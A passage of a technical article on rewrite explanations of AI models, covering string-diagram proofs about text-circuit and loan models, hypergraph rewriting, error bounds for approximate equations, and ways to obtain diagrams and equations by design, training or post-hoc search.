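If the text then mentioned that Harmonica mourns Claudio, a "mourns" box would sit between "hanged" and "alive?". The equation would no longer match, and the proof would need another equation for the fact that mourning people does not bring them back to life. People find this too obvious to mention, but a trained model might not satisfy it. Each such equation is a specific, checkable claim.

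### Why one loan model has a proof and another does not

Tull and colleagues also describe a case in which a proof seems to be available and isn't. A language model decides whether to grant loans, and only its overall inputs and outputs have an interpretation. Someone observes that it treats employed homeowners as "reliable" and that it would give a loan to a "reliable" applicant. If M₂ is the model run on two inputs, we can write these observations as

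M₂(employed, homeowner) ≈ reliable

M₂(reliable, loan?) ≈ yes

The two observations support a claim only about M₂(M₂(employed, homeowner), loan?), in which someone runs the model once and feeds the result back in. The model processes an employed homeowner's loan application as M₃(employed, homeowner, loan?), a single run on three inputs. Tull and colleagues point out in a footnote that nothing in the structure relates the two-input and three-input versions of the model, so the observations don't establish that the applicant will get a loan. The only way to find out whether the three-input equation holds is to check it directly. Showing a transformer's attention heads does not help, because uninterpreted boxes cannot appear in a rewrite explanation.

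The contrasting case is a sequence model, such as a recurrent network drawn as a column of word boxes. If ⋆ is the state before any words arrive, the application is the diagram loan? ∘ homeowner ∘ employed ∘ ⋆. The corresponding observations are

homeowner ∘ employed ∘ ⋆ ≈ reliable ∘ ⋆

loan? ∘ reliable ∘ ⋆ ≈ yes

This time, homeowner ∘ employed ∘ ⋆ is a piece of the application's diagram. Replacing it gives loan? ∘ reliable ∘ ⋆, which is approximately "yes".

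The difference depends on whether the phrase "employed homeowner" has a place in the diagram. In the sequence model, the loan question acts on the state computed for those two words. Composition is associative, so any run of consecutive words forms a replaceable piece. In M₃, all three inputs enter one box together, so no wire carries a value for the first two alone. The readability of the wires matters much less, since the proof works even though nobody can read the recurrent network's hidden state.

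The proof has a drawback that Tull and colleagues do not discuss. If two texts lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network must give the same answer to every later question about them. A network that satisfied the "reliable" equation exactly could not distinguish an employed homeowner from any other reliable person, even when asked whether the applicant owns a home. If the equation held only approximately, the states could differ, but later boxes would have to detect that small difference. The Follows equation avoids this problem by including the question, so it makes Alice equivalent to Bob only for "where" questions.

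Splitting the wire also avoids this problem. In another example from Tull and colleagues, a sequence model represents foods with separate wires for colour and taste, so an equation about taste need not erase the colour. The equations amount to "yellow is a colour", "a yellow banana is sweet" and "sweet is not bitter". Together they explain why the model answers that a yellow banana is not bitter.

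None of these proofs comes from a trained model. Tull and colleagues call their examples toys and acknowledge that nobody had yet shown in practice that sufficiently rich models can be trained to satisfy such equations, whether engineers build the equations in, train for them or find them afterwards. In slides on trained text-circuit models, Quantinuum does compare diagram fragments this way, and calls the equations "axioms".

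### What the definition lets through

Tull and colleagues require every diagram in the equations to be interpreted to rule out one kind of empty explanation, in which someone traces an input through every neuron of a network and presents the resulting hundreds of diagrams as the reason for the output. They do not test the definition against the cases that follow, so the verdicts on those cases are based on its wording.

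One such case is an explanation that assumes its own conclusion. Every box in the Alice diagram has a name, and so does the answer. The equation "whole diagram = kitchen" is therefore an equation between interpreted diagrams, and a list containing only that equation proves the result in one step. The same works for the language model for loans if someone labels its single box "loan assessment". M₃(employed, homeowner, loan?) ≈ yes then counts as a rewrite explanation of itself, provided it is true. In their introduction, Tull and colleagues write that typical AI models will not allow any "non-trivial" rewrite explanations. They evidently mean to exclude such cases, but they don't specify what makes an explanation trivial, either in the definition or in the discussion around it.

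Adding the missing condition is difficult. Banning any equation that contains the whole diagram wouldn't be enough, because someone could drop Claire and the garden and assume the rest. Requiring general equations such as Follows, which holds for any two people, would rule out "(age 21–23) ∘ 22 = 1", a good step that concerns a single age. A more promising test is what else can be derived from the list of equations. The answers to endlessly many stories follow from the Follows and Is-in equations, with one more for each place, whereas the one-line explanation covers a single story and needs a new equation for the next.

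The definition also sets no limit on length, so a proof with ten thousand steps qualifies, just as an enormous decision list still counts as interpretable. The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. If a thousand people stand in a line, each following the one in front, the proof uses the Follows equation 999 times, but a single sentence can summarise it. A thirty-step proof that uses thirty unrelated equations would be much harder to take in. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* addresses this by scoring explanations on their complexity, measured by description length, as well as on their faithfulness to the model.

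The definition allows different proofs of the same output and gives no rule for choosing between them. Suppose the arrest model assesses a 19-year-old man with four prior offences. One proof uses his age and sex, and the other uses only his record. Both are valid because "first" outputs 1 if any rule does. But if he sees only the proof from his record, he won't learn that the model would predict his arrest even with a clean record, since he would still be a man between 18 and 20. Tull and colleagues criticise post-hoc explanations for being non-unique and seemingly adjustable at will, and a bank or a court could select among rewrite explanations too. But every proof from true equations is correct about the model and contains no false approximation, even if someone chooses it to mislead.

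A box may not do what its name suggests, as in the untrained text circuit, and a true equation does not always expose the mismatch. Suppose training has produced a "follows" box that swaps its two wires, so that Alice leaves with Bob's state and Bob with hers. This box satisfies the Follows equation exactly, because asking where Alice is after the swap is the same as asking where Bob was before it. The swap is also a channel, so the whole proof holds and the model correctly answers "kitchen". But following somebody does not mean trading places with them. The fault would appear if someone asked where Bob is, since the model would give Alice's old location. Adding the Leader equation to the list would exclude the swap, though other wrong boxes might satisfy both equations.

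A wrong label is easier to spot when the values on the wires have meanings. If a box labelled "age 21–23" also accepted 24-year-olds, then "(age 21–23) ∘ 24 = 1" would be a true equation about the model, and anyone who read it would see that the label was wrong. The numbers on Alice's and Bob's wires have no such meaning, so a reader can detect a wrong label there only by asking the model questions whose answers are in plain words.

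## Finding a proof by machine and bounding its error

The proofs so far were short enough to find by hand. A text of fifty sentences gives a diagram with at least fifty word boxes, and most people would want to use a program for a diagram that size. A program can easily check a finished proof by confirming that each replaced piece matches one side of a listed equation. Finding a proof is harder because many equations may apply in many places, and most sequences of replacements don't lead to a proof.

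### Storing a diagram and replacing a piece

The same diagram can be written as many different formulas. Two columns of boxes side by side, for example, can be (c ⊗ d) ∘ (a ⊗ b) or (c ∘ a) ⊗ (d ∘ b), and the piece that an equation needs may be visible in only one of them. In *String Diagram Rewrite Theory I*, Bonchi, Gadducci and colleagues (2020) argue that a program working on formulas must keep rearranging them to find a match, which soon becomes intractable even for simple sets of rules. They instead store a diagram as a hypergraph, which records only the connections.

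A *hyperedge* is like an edge in an ordinary graph, but it can join any number of nodes instead of just two. The program stores a string diagram as a hypergraph, with a node for each stretch of wire between boxes and a hyperedge for each box. Each hyperedge has ordered lists of input and output nodes. The program also records which nodes are the diagram's open ends. As *Rewriting in Free Hypergraph Categories* (2017) explains, a single hypergraph represents all the equivalent ways of drawing the diagram, which makes matching easier.

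Take the question "Where is Alice?" from the kitchen story, after Claire and the garden have dropped out. Leaving aside the initial states, the program stores

- is-in: (b₀, k₀) → (b₁, k₁)
- follows: (a₀, b₁) → (a₁, b₂)
- where: a₁ → answer
- disc: b₂, and another disc: k₁

The program stores the left side of the Follows equation in the same way, as a "follows" box from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁), a "where" box from x₁ to z, and a discard on y₁. The open ends are x₀, y₀ and z. The program finds a match by setting x₀ to a₀, y₀ to b₁ and z to the answer. It deletes the three matched boxes and the nodes inside the match, a₁ and b₂, but keeps the nodes at the open ends. It then attaches the right side of the equation to them, which is a discard on a₀ and a "where" box from b₁ to the answer. The Is-in equation now matches, and the next replacement moves the question to k₀.

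This procedure is called *double-pushout rewriting*. A pushout glues two graphs together along a shared part. The first pushout glues the left side of the equation to its surroundings to give the original diagram, and the second glues the right side to the same surroundings to give the rewritten diagram.

Finding a match takes little computation if the left side is connected. Each wire leaves at most one box and enters at most one, so once the program has picked a "follows" box to try, the wires determine where all the other boxes must be. This also works with copying, because the program can treat it as a box with one input and two outputs. According to *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025), researchers have since found how to build the laws of copying and discarding into the hypergraph, so a program doesn't have to apply them as separate steps.

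But some matches in the hypergraph aren't pieces that someone could cut out of the drawing. Suppose an equation lets "Alice hired Bob" and "Alice thanked Claire" swap when nothing happens to Alice in between. The text is "Alice hired Bob. Bob briefed Claire. Alice thanked Claire." Both boxes match, since the briefing doesn't touch Alice's wire. After the swap, thanking would come before hiring on Alice's wire, hiring before briefing on Bob's, and briefing before thanking on Claire's. These orderings form a loop, so the diagram isn't valid. In *String Diagram Rewrite Theory II*, Bonchi, Gadducci and colleagues (2021) exclude such cases by requiring the match to be *convex*, meaning that any path that starts and ends inside it also stays inside it. They prove that with this restriction a program makes exactly the replacements that are valid for string diagrams.

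### When the search ends

An equation can be applied in either direction, so a program that uses both can get stuck in a loop. The usual remedy is to turn each equation into a *rule* that can only be applied from left to right.

A set of rules *terminates* if no diagram allows an infinite sequence of replacements. A program can then apply rules wherever they fit and is sure to stop. The rules of the kitchen story terminate because every step removes one box that is not a discard, whether it applies the Follows rule, the Is-in rule or the rule for a place, or passes a discard through a channel. A diagram with fifty non-discard boxes therefore allows at most fifty steps.

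Stopping is no help if the program stops in the wrong place. The sequence model for loans, with its equations treated as exact for the moment, has the rules

homeowner ∘ employed ∘ ⋆ → reliable ∘ ⋆

loan? ∘ reliable ∘ ⋆ → yes

Suppose someone also finds that the model treats "employed" as "salaried", and adds the rule employed ∘ ⋆ → salaried ∘ ⋆. If the program uses this rule first, it reaches loan? ∘ homeowner ∘ salaried ∘ ⋆, where no other rule applies, and so it misses a two-step proof.

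A set of rules is *confluent* if, whenever two sequences of replacements lead from one diagram to different results, further replacements can bring the results together again. The program then never has to go back and try another order. The loan rules become confluent if we add homeowner ∘ salaried ∘ ⋆ → reliable ∘ ⋆. The new rule follows from the equations already there, so it needs no new evidence about the model. A method called Knuth–Bendix completion looks for results that the rules can't bring together and adds the missing rules automatically, although for some sets of equations it never finishes.

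With both properties, every diagram has a single *normal form*, the diagram that remains when no rule applies. A program can decide whether two diagrams are equal under the equations by rewriting both to normal form and comparing the results.

For ordinary formulas, once the rules terminate, one can test confluence by checking only the overlaps, where two rules apply to the same part. Bonchi and colleagues show that this isn't enough for string diagrams. In their counterexample, adapted from one by John Power, two rules apply to separate parts of a diagram and still interfere with each other. Matches must be convex, meaning that no path leaves a match and comes back into it, and applying one rule can create such a path for the other rule's match. The kitchen rules avoid this problem because each left side includes whatever is attached to the outputs of its word box, so no path can leave and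 return. They overlap only when someone discards the answer itself, and then everything disappears whichever rule is applied first.

No program can decide, for every finite set of equations, whether two diagrams are equal under those equations. Emil Post and Andrey Markov proved this independently in 1947 for strings of symbols, which are the simplest kind of diagram. In a sequence model, every equation between diagrams is an equation between two strings of words. One can choose such equations to mimic the steps of any computer program, so that two particular strings are equal exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

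Despite this result, a program that tries all sequences of replacements, shortest first, will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever without establishing that. Anyone can still run the model to see its answer, but we may be unable to tell whether the listed equations account for that answer.

Terminating, confluent rules are the best case. If the rules terminate but aren't confluent, the program can still try every order of applying them and finish, although the number of orders may be enormous. If the rules never make a diagram larger, applying them from left to right can produce only finitely many diagrams. A program that records the diagrams it has visited can search them all, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the starting diagram.

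Several programs already support reasoning with string diagrams. Bonchi and colleagues mention Quantomatic, a proof assistant that represents diagrams as graphs. PyZX simplifies diagrams of quantum circuits, and Chyp, a more recent proof assistant by Aleks Kissinger, uses hypergraphs. The user supplies the equations, and the program derives or checks what follows from them. None of the three was built to explain AI models or to test whether a trained box satisfies an equation. In 2024, Tull and colleagues still listed software for generating and examining rewrite explanations as future work. Such software would also have to track how far each equation is from holding, because trained boxes will seldom satisfy one exactly.

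### How errors add up

Tull and colleagues suggest measuring the failure with a *norm*, which assigns a size ‖f‖ to each process and to the difference between two processes. The approximate equation f ≈ g with error ε then means ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε. For the error to stay under control inside a larger diagram, they ask that

‖g ∘ f‖ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖f‖ and ‖f ⊗ g‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ‖g‖

Suppose L and R differ by at most ε, and we replace L with R between two other boxes k and h. If the processes are linear, as probability channels and quantum operations are, then the change to the whole diagram is

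h ∘ (L ⊗ id) ∘ k − h ∘ (R ⊗ id) ∘ k = h ∘ ((L − R) ⊗ id) ∘ k

A plain wire has norm 1, so only the norms of the surrounding boxes can enlarge the error, and the size of this change is at most ‖h‖ · ε · ‖k‖. A proof takes several such steps, from D₀ to D₁ and so on up to Dₙ, and the distance from D₀ to Dₙ is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive diagrams.

The approach comes from *Picture-perfect Quantum Key Distribution* (Kissinger, Tull and Westerbaan, 2017), which analyses a way of agreeing on a secret key by sending quantum signals. The paper first proves with exact diagrams that an eavesdropper who doesn't disturb the signals learns nothing. It then repeats the proof with approximate equations to find out how much she could learn by disturbing them slightly. The error grows most in the step where two processes are shown to be close because they are close once part of their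 output has been discarded. This step turns an error of ε into 2√ε, so 0.0001 becomes 0.02. A rewrite explanation avoids this increase because it only replaces pieces, and each replacement adds an error proportional to ε.

For probability channels, a convenient distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance between two channels is the total variation between their outputs for the worst possible input. Feeding both outputs into the same further channel can't make them easier to tell apart, so later boxes never increase the distance. Earlier boxes don't either, because the distance already covers the worst input. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the errors of the separate steps.

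Suppose a proof of the answer "yes" has three steps with errors 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The total error is at most 0.10. The proof ends at a diagram that gives "yes" with probability 1, so the model must give "yes" with probability at least 0.90. With sixteen steps of 0.03 each, this lower bound would be 0.52, which still guarantees a majority. With twenty such steps, the total error may reach 0.60, and the bound falls to 0.40, which does not.

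The actual error will often be smaller than the sum, since errors in opposite directions cancel. But it can reach the sum in a line of people who each follow the one in front, because every use of the Follows equation could take another 0.03 away from "kitchen" without violating the equation. For the line of a thousand people, a proof that guarantees a majority for "kitchen" needs an error below about 0.0005 per use. The bound improves if the steps replace separate pieces of the original diagram instead of building on one another. The old and new versions of each piece can then agree with probability at least 0.97 given the same input, and twenty of them all agree with probability at least 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

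In *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024) turn this bookkeeping into a formal logic. They write f =_ε g for "f and g are at distance at most ε" and give rules for deriving new statements of this form from old ones. For example, if f₀ =_ε f₁ and g₀ =_δ g₁, then g₀ ∘ f₀ and g₁ ∘ f₁ are at distance at most ε + δ. They prove the logic complete, meaning that any bound that holds in every model of a set of approximate equations can be derived from that set. They also give a short list of equations from which one can derive the exact total variation distance between any two tables of probabilities. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) takes up the same task for nondeterministic processes.

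For probability tables, Lobbia and colleagues take the error of two boxes side by side to be the larger of their two errors. This rule doesn't carry over to text circuits. It is correct in their example because each wire stands for one possible outcome, such as "rain" or "sun", and only one of them happens. In a text circuit, the wires for Alice and Bob are both present together. If two boxes each go wrong independently with probability 0.03, they are both right with probability 0.97², or about 0.94, so the error of the pair is close to 0.06 rather than 0.03.

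When equations are approximate, a program should search for the proof with the smallest total error. With exact equations, confluence means that the order of the steps doesn't matter, but with approximate ones the order can change the error bound. Suppose the equation from employed homeowner to "reliable" has error 0.03, and "employed means salaried" has error 0.02. The rule added to make the set confluent, from salaried homeowner to "reliable", then has error 0.05, because its proof uses both equations. Going straight from employed homeowner to "reliable" gives an error of 0.03, but reaching the same diagram by way of "salaried" gives 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. To find the smallest total, a program can treat each error as the distance between two diagrams and look for the shortest route.

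### Quantum models and attached systems

A rule used inside a diagram acts on only a few of the wires. For classical probabilities, the other wires don't affect the error bound, even if they are correlated with the rule's input, because every joint distribution is a mixture of definite cases and the error in each case is at most ε.

Entangled quantum states are not mixtures of this kind, so the same argument fails. Two known channels on six qubits have outputs that differ by at most about 0.03 for every input taken on its own, measured by trace distance, the quantum counterpart of total variation. But if the input is entangled with six more qubits that the channels don't act on, the joint outputs can be at distance 1, so a single measurement always tells the channels apart. In a quantum text circuit, earlier words can entangle Alice's register with Bob's. An equation about Bob's register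 that is accurate to 0.03 when tested on that register alone might therefore be useless in a story that also contains Alice.

For this reason Kissinger and colleagues use the *completely bounded norm* for quantum operations:

‖Φ‖_cb = supₙ ‖idₙ ⊗ Φ‖

Here idₙ is a plain wire for an extra system of dimension n, and the supremum is over all n. The completely bounded norm satisfies the rule for f ⊗ g used in the derivation, whereas the ordinary norm on the right, applied to f alone, does not. An error bound proved with the completely bounded norm therefore holds whatever else is in the diagram.

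### Neural models and amplified errors

Neural boxes aren't linear, so the difference between a box's outputs for L and R is not its output for L − R, and the derivation with norms doesn't apply directly. One can instead define the distance between two networks as the largest distance between their outputs over all inputs, then work out how much each later box can increase that distance. A box has *Lipschitz constant* K if its outputs for any two inputs are at most K times as far apart as the inputs. K can easily be greater than 1, whereas a channel never increases total variation.

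If an error of 0.03 is followed by five boxes that can each double a difference, the error at the top can be as large as 0.03 × 2⁵ = 0.96. If the model picks the answer with the highest score, an error of this size would not overturn a lead of 2 for "yes", but it might overturn a lead of 1. In a proof with several steps, one multiplies each error by the Lipschitz constants of all the boxes above the replaced piece and adds the results, so an error near the bottom of a deep diagram can outweigh all the others.

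This is a reason to prefer equations that include the question. The left side of the Follows equation ends in the "where" box, which outputs the answer, so no later box can amplify the error. The boxes below don't amplify it either, provided the equation holds to within ε for every pair of states they might supply. If the equations for Follows, Is-in and the kitchen each have an error of 0.01, the total error for the line of ten people is at most 0.11, because the proof uses the first equation nine times and the others once each. The "reliable" equation in the loan model compares hidden states, so the loan question could amplify the error when it acts on them.

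### Errors measured on average

All of these bounds require ε to be the worst error over all inputs. People usually measure the average error over a set of test data, which can be small even when the worst error is large. Suppose a "follows" box satisfies the Follows equation exactly for 99 in every 100 pairs of states in the test data, and gives a completely wrong location for the remaining pair. Its average error is 0.01, but in a story where the boxes below it always produce that pair, the error is 1.

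Composition makes this hard to avoid, because each box determines which inputs the next one receives. But if no input is more than C times as common in the new diagram as in the test data, the average error on the new inputs is at most Cε. In the example, the bad pair went from one case in a hundred to every case, so C is 100 and the bound is 1, which is no better than having no bound. If a long story produces states that never occurred in testing, no value of C works.

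One could instead measure the error of each proof step on the stories of interest, using the states that arise in them. The sum of the steps' average errors bounds the average error of the whole proof on those stories. But this requires running the model's boxes on every story, and the bound may not hold for other stories.

How hard it is to find the worst error depends on what the wires carry. If a probabilistic model records only which of twenty places each person is in, the table for "follows" has 400 rows, so a program can check the Follows equation on every row. No program can check every input to a neural "follows" box, so the largest error found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst error, and the proof needs an upper bound.

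## Where the diagram and its equations come from

A program that searches for a proof needs someone to supply a starting diagram and a list of equations to apply. The diagram comes first, because the equations are about its boxes.

### Drawing the diagram

The rules of a decision list determine its diagram, as the causal graph does for a causal model. Experts may supply the graph, or causal discovery algorithms may infer its arrows from data on variables that someone has already chosen and measured. Tull and colleagues accept that building such a model for each case takes a lot of resources, but argue that high-stakes decisions sometimes justify it.

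Each text needs its own text circuit, so a program has to draw them. Duneau divides the rules for drawing them into two classes. Parsing rules split a sentence into its subject, verb, object and so on. Coreference rules identify expressions that refer to the same person or thing, so that their boxes go on the same wire. Duneau's stories come from bAbI 6, a set of very simple artificial texts with only two types of sentence. In these texts, coreference means linking one "Alice" to the next. A program for ordinary text would also have to work out who "she" and "Bob's sister" are. Duneau avoids idioms, composite nouns and words whose meaning depends on context.

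Checking a proof will not reveal a coreference mistake. Suppose that in "Claire met Alice. She went to the kitchen", "she" is Alice, but the program puts the second sentence on Claire's wire. Every step of a proof about Alice's location may then be correct, even though the diagram represents a different story from the one in the text.

### Learning the variables from data

Neither grammar nor a causal graph is available for raw images or sensor readings when nobody has said what the variables are. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover them. It assumes that hidden causal variables Z\* produced the observations, and trains an encoder whose outputs Z should match them. An exact match is generally impossible without further assumptions, so researchers usually aim for

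Z_j = ψ_j(Z\*_π(j))

where π reorders the variables and each ψ_j is an invertible change of scale. One output might then carry brightness on an unfamiliar scale, and a person would still have to discover that it was brightness and name the wire. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also describes a weaker goal, which is to recover blocks of variables. A block containing position and speed in an unknown mixture could have a name, but nobody could read off either quantity from its individual numbers.

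The methods can do very well on synthetic data. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports that its learned variables explain 96% and 99.8% of the variance in two groups of true factors on a standard benchmark. Real data have been harder. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The images are controlled by five settings, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A network trained on the true settings can read all five from an image, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

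None of the three methods recovered the settings consistently. One method, which learns by comparing data from before and after interventions, received 60,000 images. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with a different learned variable and averages the strength of the correlations, was 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator. Its causal graphs for the real images had 7.6 wrong edges on average, and five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs. Another method, which compares different views of the same scene, recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when one of the views was a sensor reading that gave an angle almost exactly. The third method, which learns from sequences of interventions, failed on both the real and the simulated data.

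Noise in the real images probably explains the first of these failures, since the simulator removes it. For the other two methods, Gamella and colleagues could not tell whether false assumptions or problems in training caused the failures. Their test also covers only part of the problem, because they themselves chose the causal relations between the five settings.

*CausalVerse* (2025) found similar difficulties in a benchmark of 24 simulated scenes. On three image scenes, the best method without access to the true variables had an average MCC of 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on them. Five methods for video scored between 0.17 and 0.25. These tests deliberately used data that might not satisfy the methods' assumptions. For example, the best image method needs more conditions than the four in the data, and it scored clearly higher in a new scene that had enough.

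On the image scenes, a contrastive method had an MCC of only 0.43, yet its learned variables together explained 97% of the variance in the true ones. It had kept nearly all the information but mixed it across the diagram's wires. That can be good enough for prediction, but a person could not give each wire its own meaning. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that learn by predicting the effects of actions.

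Even a high score can be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that every measure it examines fails in at least one common setting. When the true variables are correlated, as causes and effects usually are, MCC can reach 0.97 for a representation that has not identified them.

All this work is aimed at finding variables and, in some cases, the arrows between them. A text circuit also needs a vocabulary of boxes that work in any combination, and Tull and colleagues leave open how much of this structure a model could learn from data. For now, a person or a parser has to supply most of the diagram used in a rewrite explanation.

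### Equations that come from grammar

A parser can supply some equations along with the diagram. "Alice likes the flowers that Bob gives Claire" conveys the same facts as "Bob gives Claire the flowers that Alice likes", but standard grammar diagrams, which draw wires between words, make the two look different. In *Grammar Equations*, Coecke and Wang (2021) remove the difference by also drawing wires inside words.

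Coecke and Wang use junctions called *spiders*, where any number of wires can meet. Connecting two spiders merges them into one. The diagram for "that" contains a spider that joins the flowers to both verbs, and it discards the sentence wire of the verb in its own clause. To avoid losing information, they build each verb's sentence wire out of copies of its noun wires. The diagrams of the two flower sentences then deform into each other, except for one crossing, which disappears if the order of the wires at a spider doesn't matter. The same technique equates "Alice is bored by the class" with "The class bores Alice", and "Alice washes Fido gently" with "Alice gently washes Fido". It also derives "whose" from "that" and "owns".

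These equations need diagrams because a *pregroup*, the usual algebra for checking grammar, records only whether one string of word types reduces to another, written x ≤ y. In a pregroup, a spider with one noun wire going in and none coming out would give n ≤ 1, where n is the noun type and 1 is the empty string. The reverse spider would give 1 ≤ n, so a noun would be equivalent to no word at all. Diagrams avoid this problem because they also record how the types connect.

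Text circuits are based on the same principle. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats texts with the same circuit as having the same meaning, and calls the differences in wording "grammatical bureaucracy". A model built on these circuits gives the same answers for two wordings that share a circuit, even before training, but it can't distinguish them when the wording matters. Coecke and Wang note that, in a wider context, the two halves of the flower sentence could be causally connected, and the two versions might then differ in meaning.

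The Follows equation also can't come from grammar, because grammar doesn't determine what following does to someone's location. The equation is about the "follows" and "where" boxes themselves. Tull and colleagues suggest that a designer could build it into those boxes, train them to satisfy it, or check after training whether they satisfy it.

### Building an equation in

To build in the Follows and Is-in equations, Tull and colleagues split each noun wire into a representation wire and a location wire. The "where" box reads only the location. If Alice enters "follows" with representation r_A and location l_A, and Bob with r_B and l_B, one can write the box as

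follows(r_A, l_A, r_B, l_B) = (r_A′, l_B, r_B′, l_B)

A trained network computes the new representations r_A′ and r_B′ from the old ones. The designer fixes the rest of the box, which discards Alice's old location and gives her a copy of Bob's. Asking where Alice is then returns l_B, as the Follows equation requires, whatever the network has learned. The Leader equation also holds, because Bob keeps his location. The "is in" box copies the kitchen's location to Bob in the same way.

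The equations then hold exactly for every state, so a proof about a thousand people in a line accumulates no error. The design relies on copying, so a quantum circuit could use it only if the circuit's location wires carried classical data.

But the designer has now solved the location task by hand. No trained parameter affects the answer to "Where is Alice?", and a short program that kept a table of people and places would give the same answers. Training still matters for other questions, such as whether Alice is afraid of Bob, but their answers depend on the representation wires, which are as unreadable as before. The designer also has to write a location rule for every verb, including "visits", "chases" and "leaves".

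A built-in rule can give the wrong answer even when the model applies it exactly. If the parser uses the same box for "Alice follows Bob's advice", the model will move Alice to wherever Bob is. If Bob walks to the garden after Alice has followed him into the kitchen, the model leaves her in the kitchen, because the box copied his location only once. More training would not correct either answer. Building in a known rule makes more sense when it covers only a small part of the task. For example, a model that identifies who could have witnessed a theft might use fixed rules for locations and learn the rest.

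### Training the boxes to satisfy an equation

The designer can instead leave the boxes free and penalise them for violating the equation. Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, treat equations as the essential content of a training objective. For equations L₁ = R₁, L₂ = R₂ and so on, the loss has the form

loss = task loss + Σᵢ λᵢ · E_{x∼Xᵢ}[Dᵢ(Lᵢ(x), Rᵢ(x))]

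Training draws inputs x from a chosen distribution Xᵢ and runs both sides of the equation on them. Dᵢ measures how far apart the results are, and the weight λᵢ sets how much the equation matters relative to the others. For the Follows equation, the penalty compares the answer to "Where is Alice?" after she follows Bob with the answer to "Where is Bob?" before she does. The designer still has to know the rule, but doesn't have to decide how the wires store a location.

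Familiar objectives already take this form. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses data and a decoder that restores it, trained to satisfy the equation dec ∘ enc = id. Fan and colleagues apply the same idea to a stack, a store of items in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the latest one. Their main equation is pop ∘ push = id. They trained networks for the two operations on pictures of simple shapes, using 16 numbers for each compressed picture and 64 for the whole stack. The networks could restore up to four pictures, the most that fit if each needs its own 16 numbers. A proof about a stack of ten pictures therefore couldn't use this equation, even if it held well for four.

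They built the training stacks by applying the push network repeatedly, so the penalty covered states that the model produces. A designer of text circuits could likewise take the states of Alice and Bob from randomly generated stories, because states made of random numbers might never occur in any story.

Their main experiments concern editing one attribute of a piece of data and leaving everything else alone. The equations come from database theory, where a pair of operations called a *lens* reads and updates part of a record. Here get(d) reads the attribute of d, and put(d, a) changes it to a:

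- Classify: get(d) is the correct label of d
- PutGet: get(put(d, a)) = a
- GetPut: put(d, get(d)) = d
- Undoability: put(put(d, a), get(d)) = d

If the attribute is a shape's colour, PutGet requires that a shape painted blue reads as blue. GetPut requires that painting a red shape red changes nothing. Undoability requires that changing the colour and then changing it back restores the original picture.

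Fan and colleagues first tested this on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of a single ellipse, rectangle or triangle in red, green or blue. The networks had 644,130 parameters in total and trained for 100,000 steps. To balance the terms, the researchers gave the autoencoder equation a weight of 100, Undoability 10 and GetPut 1. The trained put networks could change the shape or colour while preserving the other properties. They also produced orange and cyan shapes, although the training labels had only three colours.

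Another attribute, "blue-circleness", measured how close a shape was to being a blue circle. Many different pictures have a score of 0, so changing the score can destroy the information needed to undo the change. The researchers added a wire of eight numbers to hold that information. This made it possible to satisfy the equations, but the new wire has no interpretation.

On handwritten digits, put changed the digit and kept its slant and stroke weight. On photographs of faces, a model with 1,071,749 parameters learned to add or remove a smile. It could also produce intermediate smiles, although the labels recorded only whether a person was smiling. In this model, put only added a vector to the compressed face, and the researchers found that this restriction made training more stable.

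The evidence for these edits is mainly example pictures. A low training loss would not be enough for a rewrite proof either, because it measures only the average error.

The equations helped less with text. Fan and colleagues took a transformer that rewrites restaurant and business reviews with the opposite sentiment and trained it further on 450,000 sentences. A separate classifier judged how often the rewritten sentence had the requested sentiment:

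| Further training | Requested sentiment achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| Original objective only | 85.7% |
| Lens equations only | 84.1% |
| Both | 85.1% |

They report no statistically significant differences. When they trained a model to edit film reviews, `put` often returned the review unchanged, regardless of the requested sentiment. Returning the review unchanged satisfies GetPut and Undoability perfectly and violates only PutGet, and the penalty for violating PutGet was too weak to make the network edit the reviews.

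The kitchen equations can also be satisfied trivially. If the "where" box answered "kitchen" to everything, the two sides of the Follows, Is-in and Leader equations would always agree. Only the task loss, which compares the answers with the true locations, would penalize such a box. Low penalties on the equations are therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about locations.

Other loopholes survive even when every listed equation holds. Suppose put turns a shape upside down whenever it changes the colour, and get ignores orientation. Changing the colour back also turns the shape the right way up, so all four equations are satisfied. Fan and colleagues exclude this with another equation,

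PutPut: put(put(d, a), a′) = put(d, a′)

Going from red to blue to green would turn the shape over twice, while going straight from red to green would turn it over once. Detecting a put that adds a red circle beside a blue square, just to make get return "red", requires another network that learns to recognise unrealistic pictures. Fan and colleagues saw signs that these additions make training less stable. In PutPut, for example, put appears on both sides, so the target changes as the network learns.

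### Looking for equations after training

The remaining option is to train the model on its task alone and then check which equations it satisfies. To test an equation, one runs the two diagram fragments it equates on the same inputs and keeps it if the outputs are close enough, as Duneau does with a trained text-circuit model. This doesn't interfere with training, and it can reveal rules that nobody expected, including mistaken ones. But there may be no useful equations to find.

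The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of boxes. With three people, a verb that relates two of them can take six ordered pairs, so ten such verbs give 60 ways to add a verb box. Two boxes give 3,600 fragments and about 6.5 million pairs to compare, and three boxes give 216,000 fragments and about 23 billion pairs. A program can avoid most of the comparisons by running each fragment once on a fixed set of inputs and grouping fragments with similar outputs, but each extra box still multiplies the number of fragments by 60.

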